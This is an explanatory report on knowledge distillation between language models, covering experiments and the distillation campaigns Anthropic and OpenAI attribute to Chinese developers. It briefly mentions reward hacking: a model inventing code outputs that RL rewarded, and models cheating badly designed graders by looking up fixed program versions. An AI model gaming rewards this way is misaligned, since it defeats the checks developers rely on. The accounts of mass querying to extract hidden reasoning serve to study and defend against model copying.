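Training a student on the traces of a model that is better at mathematics can make the student worse at it. In that experiment, the weak open model scored 81.4% on MATH-500 and Qwen scored 71.2%, but training on the weak model's traces lowered Qwen's score to 63.2%.

Off-model training is supervised fine-tuning on text from a different model. In 2026, researchers trained several student models on other models' answers to everyday chat prompts from Stanford Alpaca, then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their ability to follow instructions and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which each answer is a single token. But some became much worse at MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which need long reasoning, and their scores fell most on the harder problems. Removing the few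 simple mathematics questions from the training prompts made no difference.

Qwen models got worse even after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger, and a regression over all the teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good. These results suggest that the students weren't simply copying the faults of a bad teacher.

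How improbable the teacher's answers were to the student only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were even less probable to the student than chat answers but did much less harm. This counts against one possible explanation, that very improbable text changes the student's weights erratically.

The researchers tested whether fine-tuning had merely added noise to the weights, in which case the damage should have appeared everywhere. They marked half the training examples as mode A and half as mode B. The trained student did badly at mathematics in mode B but as well as before in mode A.

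They think the real cause is that training on another model's outputs makes a student reason in an unfamiliar style. RL taught each model to solve problems in its own way, and imitation replaces those habits with ones the student can't use well. Qwen models, for example, usually set out mathematics with formulas and formatted text, but stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

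Restoring the student's old style brought back most of its lost ability. A small amount of training on chat answers it had written before the off-model training usually raised its mathematics scores back quickly, even though those answers had nothing to do with mathematics. Beginning a solution with some of the original student's text also helped. Students lost less ability when the off-model training covered only their final answers, not their reasoning.

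The researchers regard each piece of evidence as weak by itself but find the evidence convincing as a whole. The main recovery tests all used the small Llama model as teacher, so they don't show that a student recovers as easily from a strong teacher. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems didn't consistently repair the damage, and giving a student up to 64 attempts at each problem narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

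The result explains how a copier with realistic prompts and a strong teacher can still end up with a worse model, as Lambert warned. But this damage does little to protect the teacher's owner, because the copier can repair it using only ordinary prompts and the student's own old answers. Copiers who test the student only on chat are the most likely to be affected, since they may not notice the damage.

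### Small students and strong teachers

A small student may also do better with a weaker teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. They compared solutions from a large and a small Qwen teacher, and also long and short reasoning from two teachers of equal size. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

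| Student | 3B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The two smallest students learned more from the 3-billion-parameter teacher than from one 24 times its size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 7 points lower when trained on long reasoning than on short. Larger students did better with the large teacher and with long reasoning. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The gap was smaller for a student already specialised in mathematics, and they suggest that small students struggle partly because they know too little about the subject.

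*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the comparisons with Qwen students and added each student's score before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the original comparison had mostly measured which teacher harmed the student less. Li and colleagues' proposed remedy, mixing a little long reasoning with a lot of short reasoning, had apparently worked largely because a difference in settings gave the student fewer updates.

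Kajitsuka and colleagues also object that the original experiment kept only problems that both teachers had solved. Someone copying a model in practice would keep every problem the stronger teacher solved, and so would train on more examples and harder ones.

They then ran a comparison on 15 reasoning tasks where the students had a lot to learn, keeping all of each teacher's correct solutions. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation worked on 11 tasks. Eight of those still showed the expected pattern, in which the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost its advantage with larger ones. When they compared long and short reasoning, however, the pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. On tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher's students did as well as the other teacher's students or better.

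So the learnability gap exists, but it is seldom a good reason to prefer a much weaker teacher. Part of the gap may be the same style problem that the off-model experiments found. Li and colleagues saw that training on long reasoning or a large teacher's solutions mainly changed the student's use of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", which have more to do with style than with mathematical content.

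Choosing the right teacher is still a problem even with more access to it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes experiments in which students learned from a teacher's token probabilities during pretraining. With a fixed student and a fixed amount of training text, better teachers produced better students up to a point, but beyond that point, even better teachers produced worse students. More training text changed which teacher was best.

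### What token probabilities add

A written answer is a single draw from the teacher's distribution. If the teacher gives "parser bug" a probability of 0.8 and "bad test" 0.2, one answer shows only one of these diagnoses. To estimate the 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05, a copier would need 64 answers, since $0.8 \times 0.2 / 64 = 0.05^2$. If the diagnoses begin with different tokens, an interface that reports token probabilities gives both probabilities after one request.

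With access to the token probabilities, the student can learn how likely the teacher rated alternative outputs as well as which output it produced, as Hinton's student models did with images of digits. These probabilities can reveal abilities close to the ones the prompts cover, as they did in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

Token probabilities are less useful to an outsider than they sound. Interfaces usually report only a few likely alternatives, and models from different families divide text into different tokens. If the teacher treats "database" as one token and the student treats it as two, the copier can't simply match their probabilities token by token. Training on single answers may also work well enough, as it did for Kim and Rush's translation student models. Even detailed probabilities only describe how the teacher would respond to the prompts the copier has sent.

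### How errors grow along an answer

When a student model trains on fixed answers, it learns to predict each token from text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text. If it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, the training data contains no examples of how to continue.

Suppose the student goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token as long as everything before it is correct, and that in the worst case one mistake ruins the rest of the answer. A mistake at token $t$ of a $T$-token answer then ruins $T - t + 1$ tokens, so

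$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ruined tokens}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

The bound grows with the square of the length of the answer. A student that makes one mistake in every 10,000 tokens ruins an average of 48 tokens in a 1,000-token answer and 3,679, or 76 times as many, in a 10,000-token answer.

If the student can recover, and no mistake spoils more than 50 tokens, the expected number of spoiled tokens is at most $50\,\varepsilon T$, which is 5 in the shorter answer and 50 in the longer one. Exact traces can teach the student something about recovering, because they sometimes show the teacher noticing and correcting its own mistake. But the student makes other mistakes, and fixed traces don't show how the teacher would recover from them.

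### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score it. One common score for the student's token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student writes 340 + 68 = 418, having given "418" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives it 0.001. The score is −5.7, and training makes that token less likely. If the student then writes "wait", to which it gave 0.05 and the teacher gives 0.2, the score is +1.4, and training makes the student more likely to stop and check after such a mistake. The teacher's own correct solutions would rarely show this correction, because the teacher would hardly ever write 418.

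The damage then grows more slowly as the output gets longer, but only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes and the student learns to follow the teacher. According to the survey, even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a faulty start. A low score also discourages a token without showing which token should replace it. If the student gives the right token almost no probability, it may receive little direct correction unless the teacher also supplies probabilities for the alternatives.

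An outside copier usually can't use this method in its exact form, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. Commercial interfaces that report probabilities typically do so only for the teacher's own text, so in practice the copier needs the teacher's weights.

On-policy distillation also changes how many prompts the student needs. The survey distinguishes the breadth of the prompts from the depth of the student's experience along each answer, and also considers whether the student keeps producing new attempts as it improves. One mathematics problem can lead to thousands of attempts with different mistakes, which helps explain how training on a single problem could nearly match training on a full collection. In another experiment, adding prompts made the student worse when it trained on a fixed set of its early answers, but better when it wrote new ones.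 That comparison used unequal amounts of text and only one run per setting, so it is suggestive at best.

Learning more from each prompt can make up for having few prompts within one subject, but there is much less reason to think it can replace prompts from a wide range of subjects. A student model that makes ten thousand attempts at an algebra problem will encounter many algebra mistakes but no ambiguous contract clauses.

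### The weights, and the advantage of a shared start

Someone with the teacher's weights can run the teacher or train it further without distillation. Distillation is still useful for making a different model, such as a smaller one or one that combines several experts.

The model's original developer also has the weights from which the teacher's training began. A student that starts from those weights can benefit even from prompts unrelated to the ability it is meant to learn. This is called subliminal learning, and the theorem behind it takes only a little algebra to prove.

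Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher take one small training step $u$ that makes it better at chemistry. For some prompt $x$, let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's output changes with each weight. The teacher's output on $x$ has then shifted by about $Ju$. The student now takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights change by

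$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J u \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, and it points partly in the same direction unless the teacher's output on $x$ didn't shift. Since $u$ was the direction that most quickly improved chemistry, a small enough step partly along it also improves chemistry, even if $x$ was a question about football.

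For example, suppose the model has two weights and the teacher raised them by 0.02 and 0.01. If the output on $x$ rises one-for-one with the first weight and falls one-for-one with the second, it has risen by 0.01. The student then raises its first weight and lowers its second by equal amounts. The second change is in the wrong direction, but the first change outweighs it because the teacher raised the first weight more.

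The theorem covers a single small step and guarantees only its direction, so the improvement may be tiny. It doesn't establish what happens over a long training run in which teacher and student have moved far from their starting point. It also doesn't imply that unrelated prompts are as good as relevant ones.

A copier with a different base model doesn't get even this guarantee. Individual weights in Qwen don't correspond to individual weights in GPT-6 Astra, so the teacher's change $u$ has no equivalent in the student's weights. The two models' answers also differ in many ways unrelated to chemistry, and training reduces those differences too. The off-model experiments support this. Models trained on answers they had written themselves in the voice of a pirate lost little or no ability in mathematics, although the style was quite unlike their normal one.

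This advantage may have helped in Greenblatt's central example and in DeepSeek's transfer from Dev2 to Dev3, where teacher and student shared a base model. An outside copier can have the same advantage only if the developer has also published the base model or the copier starts from a close relative of that model.

### What the model's owner must still supply

With full access, the owner can minimise the difference between student and teacher along the student's own answers:

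$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

This objective replaces the teacher's answers $y$ in the earlier objective with the student's own. The prompts $x$ still come from $D$, which the owner has to choose, just as a copier with unlimited queries does.

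For agents, the owner also needs working environments, because a recording of the teacher's session can't show what happens when the student runs a command the teacher never tried. The owner must also show the teacher exactly what the student saw. The survey gives the example of a student that shortens its memory as it works. If the teacher sees the full history when it scores the student's next action, it is scoring that action in a different context from the one the student had.

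A developer that combines several experts in one student has to supply prompts from every expert's field and decide how much of each to use. In one comparison of ways to combine experts, average scores were similar but scores on individual tests differed much more, so a student can lose an ability without its average falling much. On-policy distillation kept the student closest to the experts' abilities. The distillation step cost less than a fifth as much as training with RL in each field, but the total cost, including preparing the experts, was 14% to 19% higher than the cost of the RL.

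A model's owner usually has plenty of prompts from the model's training and from customers. If a developer kept a model's weights but lost the tasks used to train it to audit accounts, the developer could still use it to audit accounts. To train a smaller model to do the same, the developer would have to collect suitable accounts again or have the original model generate them.

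## Whether reinforcement learning makes up for missing prompts

A developer whose copied data are thin or flawed can follow distillation with RL. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues tested how well this makes up for the poor data. They trained the same student models by distillation alone, by RL alone, and by distillation followed by RL.

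### Both methods on the same questions

For each student, both methods used the same public set of mathematics problems with known answers, about 8,000 in the version for weaker models. For distillation, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, itself trained by RL, wrote one solution to each problem. (The smallest student had a smaller teacher.) For RL, the student made its own attempts, and DeepSeek's method rewarded the correct ones. The researchers then tested every student on GSM8K's school problems and on two harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH-500. These are average scores on the three:

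| Student | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not run |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not run |
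| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) beat distillation for seven of the eight students. Combining the two beat either one alone for all five students that were small enough for the researchers to test the combination on. Distillation still did worse than RL when it used only the teacher's correct solutions.

Distilling before RL added 6 to 7 points to the final scores of the Llama and Gemma students, but only 0.5 to 1.3 points to those of the Qwen students. In a separate set of runs with Qwen students, distilling first made no difference after RL. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that Qwen models improve under RL almost regardless of the reward, which would make them poorly suited to studying this question.

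Qwen2.5-Math was the only student that did better with distillation than with RL. It usually solved problems by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. The made-up outputs were often right, so RL rewarded this behavior. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code. RL strengthens whatever already earns rewards, so a developer that relies on it keeps many of the student's existing methods.

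The choice of questions also mattered, and RL on badly chosen questions may well be worse than distillation. Javaheri and colleagues compared three published models built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. One RL-trained version averaged 93.6%, the student that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%, and another RL-trained version averaged 85.1%. The last was trained on the questions used for 7-billion-parameter models, which the researchers think were too easy for it. The two RL-trained models differed in other ways too.

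### Why distillation helps later RL

Accuracy on a single attempt hides part of what a student has learned. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the student solves with probability $p$ per attempt, it is $1-(1-p)^k$. Take ten problems, six easier and four harder, and invented probabilities of success:

| Student | Each easier problem | Each harder problem | pass@1 | pass@64 |
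|---|---|---|---|---|
| After RL | 0.9 | 0 | 54% | 60% |
| After distillation | 0.6 | 0.05 | 38% | 98% |

The RL-trained student is more accurate, but giving it more attempts hardly helps because it never solves the four harder problems. The distilled student solves each of them once in twenty attempts, which gives later RL some successes to reward.

Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each test question and found the same pattern. RL raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more than RL did when $k$ was large.

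They suggest an explanation based on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Distillation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$, which becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. The student therefore has to cover all the teacher's solutions. RL pushes in another direction. Suppose it maximises the expected reward $r$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus of $\beta$ times the entropy of the student's answers. Define an ideal teacher by $p^*(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then

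$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{student}}}[r(y)] + \beta H(p_{\text{student}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the student, so maximising the left side minimises the divergence on the right. That divergence averages over the student's own answers. It penalises a student heavily for often giving wrong answers but only mildly for leaving out a correct method.

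For example, suppose a problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution, and the student is too small to match the teacher exactly:

| | Algebraic | Geometric | Wrong | KL, teacher to student | KL, student to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student that uses one method | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student that uses both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

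Distillation favors the student that uses both methods, even though it is wrong 30% of the time, while RL favors the one that uses a single method and is almost always right. Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of their pass@k results speculative.

### Spoiled and approximate solutions

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way for providers to alter a teacher's outputs so that students trained on them perform worse. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student, then makes a copy of it and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that most increases its errors on a chosen task. As the teacher writes, the provider compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next token and makes the teacher favour tokens to which the altered copy gives a higher probability. Training on those tokens moves a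 student towards the altered copy. Stronger settings harm the student more but also make the teacher's answers worse for ordinary customers. On MMLU, a student trained on a teacher that scored 72% reached 52%. When the alteration lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4%, the student's score fell to as low as 40%.

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test on the smallest Qwen student and then added reinforcement learning. Their low, mild and high settings reduced the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value.

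| Solutions used for distillation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Low alteration | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Mild alteration | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| High alteration | 13.1 | 34.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the low and mild settings no longer harmed the student. The high setting still did, which the researchers attributed to the student's very bad teacher.

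This is weaker evidence against the defence than it looks, because the unaltered solutions raised the student's score after RL by only 0.3 points, which left little benefit for the alteration to remove. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters gives a better test, because unaltered solutions raised its final score from 24.3 to 27.9. When trained on solutions altered at the low and mild settings, it finished at 22.3 and 21.4, below the 24.3 it reached without distillation. Javaheri and colleagues think this may simply reflect a worse teacher, and they doubt that any provider would accept a 10% loss of accuracy. Still, the defence worked on the student that had more to gain from the teacher.

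RL did more to make up for missing reasoning. The researchers trained one Llama student on a teacher's full traces and another on approximate versions of them:

| Llama student, after RL | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Approximate traces | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Before RL, the student with approximate traces was behind on all three tests. After RL, it was level on the two harder tests but 12 points behind on school problems. A second round of distillation and RL, with harder questions, closed the gap on school problems but left the student about two points behind on those two tests. Students trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full reasoning is hidden, also caught up after RL.

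OpenAI's finding that the student trained on exact traces kept its lead after RL doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because the lead was over a student trained on plain summaries. Javaheri and colleagues also found that plain summaries brought no benefit that lasted through RL.

### Questions the students already had

Every student in these experiments had thousands of suitable questions with answers that a program could check, and the tests contained the same kind of problem. The teacher's solutions varied in quality, and RL made up for most of the difference. The results support the idea that a copier can manage with worse answers, but they don't show what happens when the copier has never thought of a kind of task.

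The loss on school problems is weak evidence that RL may not make up for missing prompts. Javaheri and colleagues think the loss happened because the training questions covered easier problems poorly, and RL on the same questions didn't repair it. Poor coverage can't be the whole explanation, since a second round with harder questions did repair it. The experiments also test distillation followed by RL only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and they include no agentic tasks.

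RL needs prompts, as distillation does, and it also needs a way to score the answers. A copier can train on a teacher's legal memo without being able to judge it, but to run RL on the same request, the copier needs a grader that can tell a good memo from a bad one. In the earlier example of 10,000 kinds of task, a copier who knows of only 2,000 can use either method only on those. The copier's model improves at the other 8,000 only if training on the 2,000 carries over to them.

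### How far RL carries over

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this with five simple environments. They are an online shop, question answering with search results, a crafting game, household chores and a grid world. The researchers trained a Qwen agent with 7 billion parameters by RL in one environment at a time and tested it in all five:

| Trained in | Shop | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
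|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 31 | 34 | 27 | 67 |
| Shop | **87** | 33 | 41 | 24 | 79 |
| Search | 47 | **46** | 35 | 17 | 80 |
| Crafting | 38 | 32 | **81** | 32 | 78 |
| Household | 34 | 30 | 36 | **92** | 73 |
| Grid world | 10 | 29 | 39 | 28 | **89** |

The agents improved much more in the environment where they trained than in the others. Counting results from a smaller model, scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, while the average change across the other four was between −3 and +7 points. Training in the grid world lowered the agent's score in the shop from 29 to 10.

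The agents generalised well within a single environment. An agent trained only on easy shopping tasks improved by 60 points on hard ones. So the copier needs a shopping environment, but not every shopping task. Training in several environments gave more balanced results.

RL on reasoning problems has similarly uneven effects. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one of six fields at a time. RL on problems about tables raised scores on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while RL on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Mathematics was among the fields that helped the others least, although developers rely on it most. Training on an even mixture of all six led to higher scores in every field tested than training on any single field.

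*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports almost the opposite about mathematics. Of the four fields it compares, mathematics was the best source of transfer. Training on mathematics improved performance in the other three, while training on database queries made performance in mathematics worse. These figures are lower bounds on accuracy rather than test scores, so they don't directly contradict Yang and colleagues. But the two papers make it hard to predict which tasks a developer should buy for broad improvement.

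RL may carry over best to fields the model already knows. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), mathematics, code and science transfer strongly because they are common in pretraining data, while abstract logic, which is rarer there, transfers very little. If so, much of the transfer would come from eliciting abilities the model already has, and RL would be less useful to a copier who wants to fill gaps in specialist work.

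*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closest to testing missing prompts directly, because it varied the prompts and the reward separately. Its models trained on either mathematics or everyday chat requests, with answers either checked by a program or scored by a reward model trained to judge quality. RL on chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics with a checker. Performance on open-ended tasks improved only with a reward model, and it improved more when the training prompts were more open-ended. So a copier apparently needs open-ended prompts but can do without mathematics prompts, which are plentiful anyway.

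RL may still generalize better than imitation. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find mathematical counterexamples also improved on ordinary mathematics tests, which the paper attributes to RL rather than to the earlier fine-tuning. However, this only shows generalization within mathematics.

Both the subject and the design of an environment matter. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents transferred better from environments that showed them more information and required more planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agents saw also made them more robust in new domains. The idealised environments described in *Learning to Act under Noise* probably lack such detail.

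In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra develops open models, said that developers already see reinforcement learning generalise in practice. But when Patel asked what might stop AI from transforming the world, Millidge described models that excel at whatever people put into a training environment and still fall short outside it.

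### What environments cost

If what a model learns through RL carries over only partly to other tasks, a developer needs many environments. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI early in 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. They reported that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex programming task could cost $20,000. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful replica of a product as complex as Slack cost about $300,000.

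At those prices, building ten tasks by hand for each of 10,000 kinds would cost between $20 million and $200 million. A leading developer can afford that. Anthropic, for example, had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. But it is a lot of money for a small company that hoped distillation would be cheap.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed found money less of a constraint than keeping quality high while producing more tasks. A poorly designed grader lets the model earn rewards by cheating, for example by looking up later versions of a program that contain the fix. Builders usually need many rounds of corrections to prevent this. Tasks also have to match the model's ability. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, so a task that is useful for training a strong model may be too hard for a weaker one to learn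 from.

The interviewees also said that good task designers know how people use AI tools in practice. Someone copying a model needs the same knowledge to choose prompts.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies. But Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, cites an estimate that four American companies have more than 75% of the market. He also reports that, for one set of test tasks, the data company Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days each building simulated firms, a total of at least 1,280 days of skilled work.

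Dagher wants the United States to stop American data companies from selling to Chinese developers, so he has reason to stress how scarce good environments are. But some of his evidence suggests that Chinese developers can get around the shortage. He cites reports that the six largest spend over $500 million a year with American data companies, so they can buy much of what they lack. He also cites the view that Chinese developers harvest American models' outputs because their own data industry is immature. If so, distillation makes up for a shortage of environments, which is the reverse of RL making up for a shortage of prompts.

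Chinese suppliers are growing too. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes UniPat, a company less than a year old that was reportedly seeking about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. The article puts the Chinese industry six months to a year behind the American one. Developers have also begun to test whether purchased data improve their models, and have dropped suppliers whose data were messy.

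Automatically generated environments are far cheaper. *EnvScaler* (2026) used language models to build tool-using environments for about $1 each, plus $0.06 per scenario, and training on them improved agents on three benchmarks. At those prices, 10,000 environments would cost less than one good replica of Slack. But cheap environments tend to be brittle. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that developers are often short of reliable interactive worlds, even when they have plenty of questions. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about hastily generated, buggy copies of websites that were useless for training. Bad environments also waste computing power, which costs $2,400 per task during RL by one estimate.

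Nobody has established how many cheap environments it takes to train a model as well as one expensive one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes building environments as still largely trial and error, with no known laws relating their number, variety or complexity to what agents learn.

Judging by prices in China, buyers seem to value data from real use highly. According to 虎嗅网's informants, one record of a user's behavior in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430), and a full recording of someone doing a piece of work can sell for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). A friend at DeepSeek advised the founder of one profitable AI application to give up the product and sell the user data his company had collected.

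## What copying between companies has achieved

Researchers ran the experiments described so far on fairly small student models, mostly with public questions. Several Chinese developers have allegedly distilled American models on a far larger scale, in some cases using their own customers' requests as prompts. The American companies accusing them have published a good deal about the prompts the developers sent, but much less about how far the developers' models improved as a result.

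### The campaigns Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek wanted reasoning on various tasks, grades it could use as rewards in reinforcement learning, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions. Moonshot wanted agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding and tool use.

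Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and infrastructure, and in some cases from what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It expressed high confidence in these identifications, but its announcement includes no logs that an outsider could check.

A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and described much larger campaigns:

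| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Collected reasoning on software engineering and long agent tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Forwarded selected requests from people using coding tools |
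| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Mostly had Claude clean up reasoning it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations and coding sessions |

These counts overstate the amount of new training data. Most of Zhipu's exchanges reworked text the company already had. Moonshot sent many of Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them.

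### How wide and realistic the prompts were

The prompts in the February campaigns covered only a few kinds of work. MiniMax sent nearly four fifths of them, almost all for coding agents and tool use. Anthropic lists concentration in a few areas and highly repetitive structure among the signs of distillation. Its example is a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning, which arrived in tens of thousands of variations.

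This repetition doesn't show that the tasks were alike, though, because thousands of prompts could each pair the same instruction with a different data set. Anthropic also finds campaigns partly by looking for repetition, so it's more likely to miss a copier whose prompts are varied and look natural.

By September the companies doing the copying had prompts written by real users. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot took conversations that their own users had started and sent them to Claude. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's sessions with Claude. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to American models, apparently to record what customers asked and what the models answered.

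Xiaomi may have done the most to get prompts. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, then extended the trial, partly to attract international developers whose sessions it could replay. Most of the replaying started as the trial was ending. Xiaomi then used Claude to reconstruct the developers' working environments from the transcripts, which is a cheap way to get realistic environments for RL.

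If Anthropic's account is accurate, these companies thought real prompts were worth some effort. The evidence is ambiguous, because a company can easily reuse prompts it already has from its users, and forwarding a request to Claude may also please the customer. The companies that replayed sessions had enough prompts but lacked good answers, so a shortage of realistic prompts mainly holds back copiers with few users.

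Anthropic also reports a result that counts against the need for a wide range of prompts. In its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning ability, which it says carries over from one field to another. But Anthropic doesn't describe the distilled model or give scores, so it's hard to tell how far the model's abilities spread or how much it could already do before distillation.

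### OpenAI's account and the replies

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to make its models reproduce reasoning that is normally hidden. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the campaign's pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

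OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and says it's unclear whether all the activity is related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

Sixteen thousand exact reasoning traces would be a useful collection, since about 1,000 were enough to greatly improve some student models' mathematics. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the prompts succeeded or what tasks they contained. The busiest days also came after Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so most of this activity can't explain K3's performance at launch.

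None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the claim and said its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

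Moonshot replied that only 37 days passed between the release of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and that of K3, according to the blogger ignacyr in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. It said this was too short to train a leading model.

### How much training data the exchanges could supply

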